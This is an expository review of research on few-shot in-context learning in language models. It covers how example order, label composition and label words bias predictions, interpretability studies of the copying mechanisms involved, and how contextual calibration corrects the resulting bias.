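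Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, tested both scores on newer models and found much smaller gains. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.2% over five datasets when the examples stayed in the order they were drawn, 72.2% with LocalE and 71.2% with GlobalE. However, they describe the scores as favouring orders with low entropy, the opposite of the original method. If their code does the same, the comparison provides little evidence about how well the original method works on these models.

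### What the label sequence leaves unexplained

The 24 orders of two Positives and two Negatives contain only six label sequences, from P P N N to N N P P, and four orders share each sequence. Those four differ only in which of the two favourable reviews comes first and which of the two unfavourable ones does. This allows the variance in accuracy to be split into two parts:

variance over 24 orders = variance of the six sequence averages + average variance within a sequence

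If models responded only to the labels, the second part would be zero. The first part is harder to interpret. The same two texts are always the Positive examples, so the sequence averages can differ even if models ignore the labels. For example, if the order mattered only through whether one particular review came last, the first part would still be a third of the total. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report this split, so there is only indirect evidence of how much the label sequence explains.

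The label sequence clearly explains some of the effect of order. GPT-3's answers shifted with it as recency bias predicts, and most bad orders in the second study produced lopsided answers. The lopsidedness explains how those orders lowered accuracy, but it could come from the last label, from an unusually persuasive review in last place, or from both.

Lu and colleagues also ranked the six label sequences by accuracy in each model and found that the rankings varied between models, seemingly at random. If every model had the same recency bias, P P N N and N N P P should have done badly in all of them. The result suggests that models differ in how they respond to position, which fits the contrast between GPT-3 and Llama-2. It can't show much more, because with only six sequences a rank correlation has to reach about 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

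Tasks without a fixed set of labels provide better evidence that the label sequence doesn't explain all of the effect of order. In a prompt with eight solved maths problems, the answers are usually all different, so there is no majority answer and no run of equal answers at the end. Li and colleagues found that accuracy still varied with order, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 1.7 on MATH, which is harder. The average on their five classification datasets was 2.3 points. Label sequences may account for some of that difference, but a large part of order sensitivity apparently doesn't depend on them.

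The kind of example that comes last can matter too. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) used prompts that mixed examples of two simple word tasks with examples of the two tasks combined. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B differed greatly depending on whether the combined examples came first, in the middle or last. The order changes which task the examples closest to the query illustrate, whatever their labels.

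### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li and colleagues asked whether the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt matters as much as the choice of examples. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, arranged each set in the same ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test cases. This gave a grid of 100 accuracies, with a row for each set and a column for each order. The average standard deviation within rows measures the effect of order, and the average within columns measures the effect of the choice of examples.

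To apply the same order to different sets of classification examples, Li and colleagues sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten rearrangements to every sorted set. If each set has two examples per class, as the set sizes suggest, then prompts with the same rearrangement have the same sequence of labels, so changes in that sequence affect the measure of order but not the measure of selection.

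Averaged over 15 models and all datasets, the standard deviation was 1.97 points when the order of the examples changed and 2.25 points when the examples themselves changed. Choosing different examples therefore caused only 14% more variation than reordering the same ones. The difference was about 9% in classification and 46% in the maths tasks.

| Model | Effect of order (points) | Effect of selection (points) |
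|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

Larger models were usually steadier, but Llama 3 8B was less steady than the 1B version. Li and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as apparently the most sensitive to order, but this holds only relative to its sensitivity to which examples were selected. The spread across orders was larger in the two DeepSeek models and in Llama 3 8B.

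Some of the similarity between the two effects may come from how they were measured. Suppose any change to the prompt makes the model right or wrong at random, with equal probability, on 100 of the 500 test cases. Accuracy would then vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point (√(100 × ¼) / 500), even if no order or set of examples were better than another. This noise would add to both measured effects and make them look more alike.

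Li and colleagues also searched for good orders. They tried up to 128 orders on 1,000 labelled development cases and used the best one on the test set. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random order may already come close. If the average order gives 80% accuracy and the best gives 84% (invented figures), a random order reaches about 95% of the best on average. Between GSM8K and MATH, a good order borrowed from one did no better on the other than a random order. This is unsurprising, since an order in these tasks is a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, and there is no reason for a rule such as "put the alphabetically third problem first" to suit another set of problems.

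### Moving the whole block of examples

Cobbina and Zhou moved a block of five examples to different positions in the prompt, without changing the examples or their order. Prompts for chat models usually have two parts, a system prompt with general instructions and a user message with the question. The researchers placed the block at the start or end of either part. They tested ten models with 1.5B to 72B weights on eight tasks, and used the start of the user message as the default position.

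Averaged over the models, placing the examples at the start of the system prompt gave the largest improvement over having no examples on four multiple-choice and classification datasets. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gain was 18 points. Moving the examples changed the answers of small models most. Up to 45.5% of Qwen 1.5B's answers on a news-topic task differed from those it gave with the examples in the default position. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's.

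Early placement was not always better. On the school maths problems, Llama 3 3B did much better with the examples at the start of the system prompt, while Llama 3 70B did much better with them at the end of the user message. Qwen 72B did slightly better with them at the end of the user message on a set of science questions.

Cobbina and Zhou call this general pattern a primacy bias, but it doesn't contradict the recency bias in GPT-3. Recency bias is about which example within the block has the most influence, and their experiments never changed the order within the block. When the examples are at the end of the user message, they follow the question they are meant to help with, so the model has to return to that question after reading five unrelated ones. This unusual layout may cause some of the damage in that position. Recency bias could also be especially strong there, since the last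 example's answer comes right before the model's own, but counts of changed answers can't show which label the model moved towards.

The highest rates of change, close to 100%, come from summarization, but they are weak evidence of harm. Cobbina and Zhou counted a summary as changed if its word overlap with a reference summary shifted by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two equally good summaries can easily differ by that much.

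### Small effects and conflicting measurements

In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) found that order had so little effect that they left it out of their models for predicting how much each example in a prompt helps or harms. They gave Qwen3-8B four examples and asked it either to judge film reviews or to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. When they put the same examples in different orders, the standard deviation of the loss was about 11% of its mean.

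The loss here is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the mean loss is 0.20, a standard deviation of 11% is 0.022, and an increase of that size lowers p from about 82% to 80%, which would change few answers. If the model gives two labels equal probability, the mean loss is 0.69, and an 11% increase lowers p from 50% to 46%, which is enough to reverse an answer. A small relative change in loss is therefore reassuring only if the model already gave its answers fairly high probability.

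An average loss can also hide a bias. An order that biases the model towards "Negative" raises the loss on favourable reviews and lowers it on unfavourable ones, and on a balanced test set much of this cancels out. Similarly, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that rearranging twelve examples left the model's average margin for the correct answer unchanged, but many individual cases could have moved in opposite directions. The same study found that the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the text counts, still favoured late examples. When the researchers disabled 24 components that normally counteract this, the model favoured whichever label came last, so at least in that network, the bias towards the last label was still present but suppressed.

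The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it:

| Study | Model and task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3 2.7B, film reviews | Lowest and highest accuracy | 54.3% and 93.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3 2.7B, film reviews | Standard deviation of accuracy | 10.7 points |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3 175B, film reviews | Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.6 points |
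| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3 175B, subjective or objective | Standard deviation of accuracy | 7.3 points |
| Li and colleagues | 15 models, classification and maths | Standard deviation of accuracy | 2.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, film reviews and coin flips | Standard deviation of loss | 11% of the mean |

The gap between the best and worst order is much larger than the standard deviation, and it grows with the number of orders tried. For 24 orders with a roughly bell-shaped spread, the gap is about four standard deviations. The 39-point gap in the first row therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points, close to the 10.7 in the second row. The average effect in the newer models, also measured as a standard deviation, is about a fifth as large.

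The effect of order depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Order has little effect when the task is easy for the model, as film reviews were for the 175B model, or when the model can't do the task at all. On Subj, GPT-3 2.7B averaged 49.1%, no better than guessing, and the standard deviation was only 2.9 points because no order helped. The effect is largest when the model has some ability but many of its answers are only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

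Experiments by Batorski and Swoboda show that the benefit of choosing a good order can vary between tasks even within the same model. Their method samples many orders, keeps those that do best on labelled data, and gradually samples more orders like them. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, measuring accuracy on separate test cases. On film reviews, where both models were already above 90%, the orders found by one version of the method added less than one percentage point. On Subj they added between 5 and 9 points, and Qwen's accuracy with 16 examples rose from 76.6% to 85.2%. Both tasks have two labels, so the difference can't come from the number of possible label sequences.

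This is a good reason not to generalize from the small effect in Qwen3-8B, since film reviews were one of the two tasks tested. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect order to matter much more in maths problems with written-out reasoning.

### Longer prompts and newer models

Newer models can read far more than four or sixteen examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put the same examples in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied between orders as the number of examples grew. On tasks without reasoning, tested with Qwen2.5-14B, the variation stayed low, which agrees with two 2025 studies the paper cites (Bertsch et al.; Baek et al.). On reasoning tasks, where each example included a chain of thought, the variation in Qwen3-14B increased with the number of examples. The paper reports the same pattern for other models, so the contrast is probably not due to the different Qwen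 versions. Each standard deviation comes from only five orders, so the true value could easily be twice the estimate or little more than half of it.

Random shuffling changes the last one or two labels, so the low variation in long classification prompts suggests that those labels lose some of their influence as examples are added. But this doesn't mean every order is safe. Shuffling hundreds of examples nearly always mixes the labels well, and will practically never put all the Positives before all the Negatives. A prompt writer who copies examples from a sorted spreadsheet produces that order, and five random shuffles don't show how it affects predictions.

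It is less clear why longer prompts become less stable in reasoning tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* argues that what the model learns from each worked solution affects how it uses the next, so the order of the solutions matters as it would in a course. Simpler explanations are possible. For example, small differences can grow at many points in a chain of thought before the final answer.

The evidence on models from 2026 mostly concerns processing lists of items, not learning from solved examples. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items in one prompt and arranged them in seven order patterns. Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, made errors that depended on the order. The researchers read all 222 chains of thought that led to a wrong answer in the main setting, and these rarely showed the model evaluating every item, although the prompt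 told it to. A model that skips list items might also skip demonstrations in a long prompt, but nobody has tested this with the same models. The most recent commercial model in the studies that rearranged demonstrations was GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, and its accuracy still varied by more than two points.

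## Prompts with only one label, and how the network copies labels

Majority-label bias should be strongest when every example in a prompt has the same label. This can happen by accident, for instance when software picks the past cases most similar to a new one and they all belong to one class. *In-Context Fixation*, a preprint by Ming Liu, tested such prompts on small models and traced the resulting errors through the network. The tracing builds on earlier research into how transformers, the type of network behind nearly all the models discussed so far, copy text from their prompts.

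### Attention heads that copy

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a component called an MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

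In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector of "sat" contains the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends mostly to tokens preceded by "cat", here "sat", and raises their probability. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this behaviour on random sequences of tokens, where phrases familiar from training can't help.

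The mechanism needs two layers because the initial vector for "sat" contains nothing about its neighbours. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a transformer with just two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs learned the mechanism when trained to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels.

A few-shot prompt repeats its format, so it gives such heads plenty to match. In the sentiment prompt with the labels P P P N, the text ends in "Sentiment:", and the words that followed "Sentiment:" earlier are the four labels. As a rough model, suppose that a head pushes the answer towards each label in proportion to the attention it gives that label:

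push(y) = Σ aᵢ, summed over the examples i whose label is y

Here aᵢ is the attention on the label of example i. The following weights are invented.

| Attention on P, P, P, N | Push towards Positive | Push towards Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Attention spread evenly across the examples produces majority-label bias, and attention weighted toward later examples produces recency bias. If all four labels were Positive, the head's entire contribution would go to Positive however it distributed its attention. Real networks combine many heads and MLPs, so this sum can't predict actual probabilities, but it shows why a prompt with only one label could be a special case.

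Copying labels can also help a model do the intended task. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "March snake: 0". The number showed the type of line: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same type, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over four equally common types. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another type. This resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which finds similar past cases and reuses their labels. Copying in this way works only if the prompt contains a similar case with the right label.

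The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is strong for small models and weaker for large ones. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues rely mainly on correlations, such as the heads forming at the point in training when in-context learning improves. They also measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, not as accuracy on labelled examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, another proposed mechanism, which pass on a compact representation of the task. Copying may therefore be only part of how models use few-shot prompts.

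### Label words as stores of information

The network can copy a label in the prompt, but because each label comes after its input, the label's vector can also hold information about that input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, argue that label words collect information from their examples in the early layers, and that later layers use it to form the answer. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5B) and GPT-J (6B) with four classification tasks and one example per class.

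To test the early stage, they cut the links through which label words receive information from the preceding text. Cutting them in the first five layers changed many answers. Cutting them in the last five layers had almost no effect, and neither did cutting off randomly chosen other words. The evidence for the later stage is a correlation. In deep layers, the more attention a label received from the answer position, the more likely it was to be the model's answer.

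Wang and colleagues then removed the examples and kept only part of what the network had computed from them. They always kept the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", because without it the models tended to answer with common words like "the".

| What remains of the examples, besides formatting | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of the label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
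| Label words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| Vectors of random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Vectors of the best of 20 random sets of other words | 41.7% | 52.3% |

In GPT-J, the label vectors preserved nearly all of the accuracy and did far better than the bare words. The vectors must therefore contain information about the examples as well as the labels. But the best random set came within about three points, so labels aren't the only words that store useful information.

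Another of their experiments, more directly relevant to label bias, adjusted how strongly each label word counted in each attention head of GPT2-XL, using four extra labelled examples per class to find good weights. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 90.1%. Adding the extra examples to the prompt instead gave only 64.8%. The weights were the same for every review, so they carried no information about which reviews were favourable. A likely explanation is that GPT2-XL could already distinguish many favourable reviews from unfavourable ones but gave one label too much weight. Because the weights differed between heads, they may also have strengthened the more useful heads.

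### Late layers that copy false labels

The logit lens shows which answer the network favours partway through its layers. It takes the last token's vector h after layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h)

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model normally uses after the last layer to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities. The method needs no extra training, but it can miss information that an early layer stores in a different form from the final layer.

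Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the lens on prompts with false labels. They swapped the labels consistently, so in a two-class task every Positive became Negative and every Negative became Positive. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with 40 examples was 28 points lower with false labels than with true ones. On tasks with more than two classes, the model increasingly chose the false label that the examples gave to the input's true class, so it was following the examples and not just making random errors.

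In GPT-J, true and false labels led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy tended to rise with true labels and fall with false ones. Disabling everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy on the false-label prompts from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it by only 1.5 points on the true-label prompts. Disabling just the late attention heads had almost the same effect, while disabling just the late MLPs did very little. The benefit was much smaller in the other two models tested this way, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights). The standard error was about 1.5 points.

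Halawi and colleagues attribute part of the damage from false labels to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input and raise the probability of those labels. They found candidates in GPT-J using a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Disabling the five strongest, about 1% of the model's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false labels on average, whereas disabling five random heads barely helped. The rest of the gap may remain because other components also copy labels, or because setting a head's output to zero disturbs the network.

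The correct answers in the middle layers apparently depended on what the label words already meant to the model, not on the prompt alone. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer gave better accuracy than chance. The late heads added the prompt's own use of the label words. When the labels are consistently swapped, following that use is arguably correct, since the examples define a clear, if unusual, task.

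### Eight examples with one label

Liu's prompts don't define an alternative mapping between classes, because every example has the same label. The main task pairs short descriptions with animals, as in "barks, fetches sticks: dog". In a one-label prompt, all eight examples have the label "cat" and the new case describes a dog. The model is correct if it gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat". None of the six base models exceeded 12%:

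| Model | Accuracy, one label | Accuracy, balanced labels (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

The balanced prompts are a weak baseline for four of these models, which average between 51% and 60% when guessing would give 50%. The large standard deviations suggest that in many runs the model chose "dog" for nearly all the descriptions or for hardly any. Those models were already strongly biased with four examples of each label.

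Other comparisons show more clearly that the single label caused the errors. Without any examples, the models that Liu checked were right in 90% to 100% of cases. Liu's three other tasks asked for positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. On these, Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B scored 84 to 100 percentage points higher with balanced labels than with one label, so their accuracy with balanced labels must have been at least 84%. The effect also worked in reverse. After eight "dog" examples, Pythia models of four sizes recognized between 0% and 10% of the cats.

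Liu tested only cases where the correct label was the one missing from the prompt, so a score of 0% here means that the model always chose the label in the prompt. On an even mix of dogs and cats, the same model would score 50%, which is no worse than guessing.

Accuracy fell as the number of "cat" labels rose from four to eight, and in Qwen3-8B the last drop was especially large. The model got 42% of the cases right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", but none with eight "cat" examples. Liu interprets this as a threshold effect. The eighth "cat" raises that label's share only from 87.5% to 100%, but it removes the only "dog" label the model could copy.

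A single corrective example worked only when it came last, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%. The 42% in Qwen3-8B could therefore be an average of prompts where the "dog" came late and prompts where it came early. Liu doesn't say which model was used in the position test, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

Other changes to the prompt didn't restore the answers. Pythia-1B still scored 0% with 16 examples of one label, compared with 65% when the labels were balanced. Five prompt layouts, tested on three Pythia models, all gave 0%. In Pythia-1B, even a standard correction for label bias left a 40-point loss on the animal task.

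All six models in the main comparison are base models. Liu also tested two instruction-tuned models, with mixed results. When the prompt was plain text, their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower with one label than with balanced labels. With the formatting that chat models normally receive, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one label than with balanced labels. Since people mostly use such models with chat formatting, the results for base models may greatly overstate the problem in practice. The tasks were also very simple, with one-word answers and only 20 to 100 test items per model, and no model had more than about 8 billion weights.

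### Labels that the examples leave out

Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense. After eight examples labeled "foo", four models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability and "dog" almost none. When the examples instead used "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" in mixed order, these five words together received between 42% and 67% of the probability, an average of roughly 8% to 13% each. "Dog" stayed below 0.2%.

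Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. The nonsense test is weaker evidence for a complete list than it seems, because at least a third of the probability went to words that were neither "dog" nor one of the five labels. The tiny probability of "dog" is also hard to interpret. In a related test with four animals, the models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% even without any examples, yet they scored at least 80% because the correct word only had to be more probable than the other three animals. The nonsense labels may simply have failed to raise the probability of "dog" the way real animal names do, rather than suppressing it.

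In the test with four animals, when the labels in the prompt were only "cat", "bird" and "fish", the missing "dog" still received 35% of the probability in Llama-3.2-1B and 41% in Qwen3-8B, but only 3.5% in Pythia-1B. With balanced labels that included "dog", it received 56%, 82% and 33% respectively. Leaving a label out therefore reduced its probability in all three models, but the two newer ones could evidently still extend the list to another animal.

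In the test with four animals, giving all eight examples the same label hurt accuracy far more than giving them random labels, many of which were false. Identical labels again gave 0% accuracy, while random labels gave 45% to 73%. Guessing would give 25%.

Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain the nonsense results, because varied labels leave no single word to copy. That would be true of a head that attends to only one label, but a head that spreads its attention over all eight labels would promote all five words, which fits the even split of the probability quite well.

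Models also copied the form of the labels. When the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", the probability of "very" as the next word rose from less than 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. The word after "very" then followed the examples. The probability of "positive" after "very" was 80% to 86% when the prompt contained only "very positive" labels, and 5% to 17% when it contained only "very negative" labels.

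### Inserting activations from another prompt

The logit lens only reads values from the network, so researchers use activation patching to find out which components affect the answer. An activation is the output of a component, such as an attention head, on a particular prompt. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save some activations from one run, insert them at the same place in the other, and measure how much the output changes.

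Liu's two prompts contained the same description of a dog, after either balanced examples or eight with the label "cat". He took the output of the attention heads at the final token from the balanced run and inserted it into the one-label run. The result is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

recovery = (P_patched − P_one-label) / (P_balanced − P_one-label)

In Pythia-1B, "dog" had an average probability of 0.048 in the one-label run and 0.443 in the balanced run. Patching layers 7, 10 and 11 of the model's 16 raised the one-label average to 0.431. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. The three averages give 97%, so the reported figure is probably a mean over individual cases.

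Replacing the attention output in all 16 layers would necessarily give 100%, because the final token gets all its information about the rest of the prompt through attention. But three layers are almost enough. Liu tried all 560 possible sets of three layers, and they recovered 18% on average. The chosen set was the second best. It also worked for new orders of the same eight examples, but it's unclear whether other examples would involve the same layers.

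Patching just four of the model's 128 heads, all within these layers, recovered 87.6% of the lost probability. But when Liu zeroed the output of the heads that had pushed most strongly towards "cat", the model still failed to answer "dog" and got worse on the balanced prompts.

These results are compatible because inserting and removing activations test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that moving activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving activations from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a component can be sufficient but unnecessary if another one does the same job. Liu suggests that the network has this kind of redundancy, with other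 heads copying "cat" when some are missing.

The 98.4% also calls for caution because the inserted activations come from a run in which the model had already processed the description of the dog. They may therefore bring the answer "dog" with them, instead of just removing the influence of the "cat" labels. The experiment identifies where information that can restore the answer enters the final token, but neither it nor the failed removal test establishes that the same heads caused the error. The evidence for the heads in GPT-J is stronger, because removing them reduced the copying of false labels.

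Liu then used the logit lens to follow the answer through the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The two prompts began to give different results at layer 3, but at layers 9 to 11 the lens showed "dog" as the favoured answer in almost 100% of cases with either prompt. With the one-label prompt, this figure fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu describes this as the model encoding the correct answer and then overriding it. Patching the best three layers of the same model recovered 41.9% of the lost probability, and patching the best five recovered 89.2%, so the effect is spread over more layers than in Pythia.

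The balanced run does not fully fit this account, because its accuracy also fell, from almost 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end. The late layers undid about half of the correct answers even when the examples contained both labels equally often. Halawi and colleagues likewise found that stopping at an earlier layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when all the example labels were correct.

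The perfect score in the middle layers may also overstate what the network recognizes, because Liu's accuracy measure counts only descriptions of dogs. If the lens at those layers favoured "dog" over "cat" for every input, it would score 100% without the network having recognized anything. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each label's probability with its median over the whole dataset, so a constant preference for one label does not raise the score. Running the lens on descriptions of cats would show whether the middle layers of Llama distinguish the two animals.

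### When balanced labels give only one answer

Copying a single label can't be the only reason a model gives the same answer to every input. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) found this failure, which they call label collapse, in prompts with equal numbers of both labels. On a balanced test with two classes, accuracy alone can't distinguish a collapsed model from one that guesses at random.

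Three of the five models tested are diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over several rounds. The other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, are autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right. Despite the paper's title, collapse occurred in both types.

Guo and Yuan kept the same film reviews and changed only the labels, using ten pairs of opposites. With one pair, for example, favourable reviews had the label "fast" and unfavourable ones "slow". The following table gives the share of answers that used the first word of each pair, after eight examples in alternating order. The correct share was about half.

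| Label words | LLaDA-Base (diffusion) | iLLaDA (diffusion) | LLaDA-Instruct (diffusion) | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| fast / slow | 100% | 49% | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |

"Strong" and "weak" were the only pair that worked in all five models. Even the natural labels for film reviews, "positive" and "negative", failed in four of them. Each condition had 200 test cases, so chance is unlikely to explain such extreme values. But each pair of words used one fixed pool of examples, and different examples might have changed the results for the less extreme pairs.

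Guo and Yuan measure the model's preference between the two words as a log-odds, which they call separation:

separation(x) = ln [P(first word | x) / P(second word | x)]

A positive value means that the model is more likely to answer with the first word for input x. The separation is an average over all inputs plus a part that changes with the input. If the average is 3 and individual reviews shift the separation by at most 1 in either direction, the model will always answer with the first word. With balanced labels, copying should push about equally towards both words, so a constant preference from another source can determine the answer.

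Much of that preference seems to exist before the model sees any examples. Of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed, 33 collapsed towards the word the model preferred in a prompt without examples. English word frequency alone doesn't explain the preference, since the more common word was favoured in only 7 of the 14 cases with a clear difference in frequency. Examples can also create or reverse a preference. Without examples, iLLaDA leaned towards "safe", but with four or more it answered "unsafe" every time. In a test with four classes, the collapsed answer matched the initial favourite in only 33% of cases, against 25% expected by chance.

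Guo and Yuan argue that collapse isn't simply a failure of induction heads. Changing only the label words could cause or prevent it, and in the strongest cases no reordering of the examples made a difference. Copying can explain why both label words become likely answers, but not why the model then answers "circle" for every input.

The diffusion process isn't the main cause either, although it made the problem worse in one case. With the labels "true" and "false", a single pass through LLaDA-Instruct still classified 65% to 94% of the inputs correctly, but after the usual rounds of filling in the answer, the model answered "true" in 69% to 99% of cases. In the test with four classes, only one of 2,901 conditions showed a clear difference of this kind.

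For word pairs with a weaker preference, the order of the examples could determine which answer the model repeated. When "ancient" and "modern" examples alternated, three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the "ancient" examples all came first and the "modern" ones last, all five models mostly answered "modern". Recency bias can explain the answers to the grouped prompts, but not the "ancient" answers to the alternating prompts, because those prompts also ended in "modern".

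One explanation for both is that the models continued the sequence of labels, as in the rule "repeat the run P P P N" from the sentiment prompt. A long run of "modern" would continue with another "modern", and strict alternation would continue with "ancient". This also fits several other cases, in which adding one example to an alternating prompt moved the model away from the label that now came last. Guo and Yuan observed this back-and-forth only with alternating labels and don't explain it. *In-Context Fixation* also reports that strict alternation of "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points in Pythia models, compared with shuffled labels. However, continuing the sequence doesn't explain why Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 still collapsed to "modern" after a mixed order of eight examples that ended in two "ancient" labels.

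## What calibration removes and what remains

A model with a label bias may still be able to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Suppose the examples in a prompt raise the probability of "Positive" by a similar amount for every review. The favourable reviews still score higher than the unfavourable ones, but the cut-off of one half is now too low. Raising it would correct the answers without changing the prompt or the model. Researchers call this kind of correction calibration. If the model scores some unfavourable reviews above favourable ones, no cut-off can separate the two groups, so the success or failure of calibration is evidence of whether a bias shifts the scores together or changes their order.

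In a film-review example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 often gave "Positive" a high probability even for unfavourable reviews, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false Positives. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Nearly all the information needed for the right answers was therefore already in the probabilities, although finding this cut-off takes labelled reviews, which users of few-shot prompts often don't have. Zhao and colleagues say that majority-label, recency and common-token biases typically cause a simple shift in the probabilities, but they illustrate this with only one prompt.

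### Dividing by the answer to "N/A"

Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without labelled data. It keeps the prompt's examples and replaces the case to be answered with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give both labels the same probability for this input, so any difference is taken as the bias of the prompt. The method then divides each label's probability for a real case by the label's probability for "N/A" and chooses the label with the largest result:

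W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹, answer = argmax of W p

Here p holds the label probabilities for the real case, p_cf holds those for the content-free input, and W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf.

In a prompt with one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 0.618 for the input "N/A", which leaves 0.382 for "Negative". If a new review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", calibration divides each probability by the corresponding one for "N/A", giving 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047. The answer changes to "Negative" because the review's probability of "Positive" was lower than that of an input with no content.

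With two labels, this procedure only moves the cut-off. The calibrated answer is "positive" if p / 0.618 is larger than (1 − p) / 0.382, which is true exactly when p is above 0.618. The procedure also only moves the cut-off on the log-odds, which Guo and Yuan call separation, and they describe every calibration method they tested as a threshold on it. In the earlier invented case, where the separation averaged 3 and no review shifted it by more than 1, a threshold of 3 would restore a mixture of answers.

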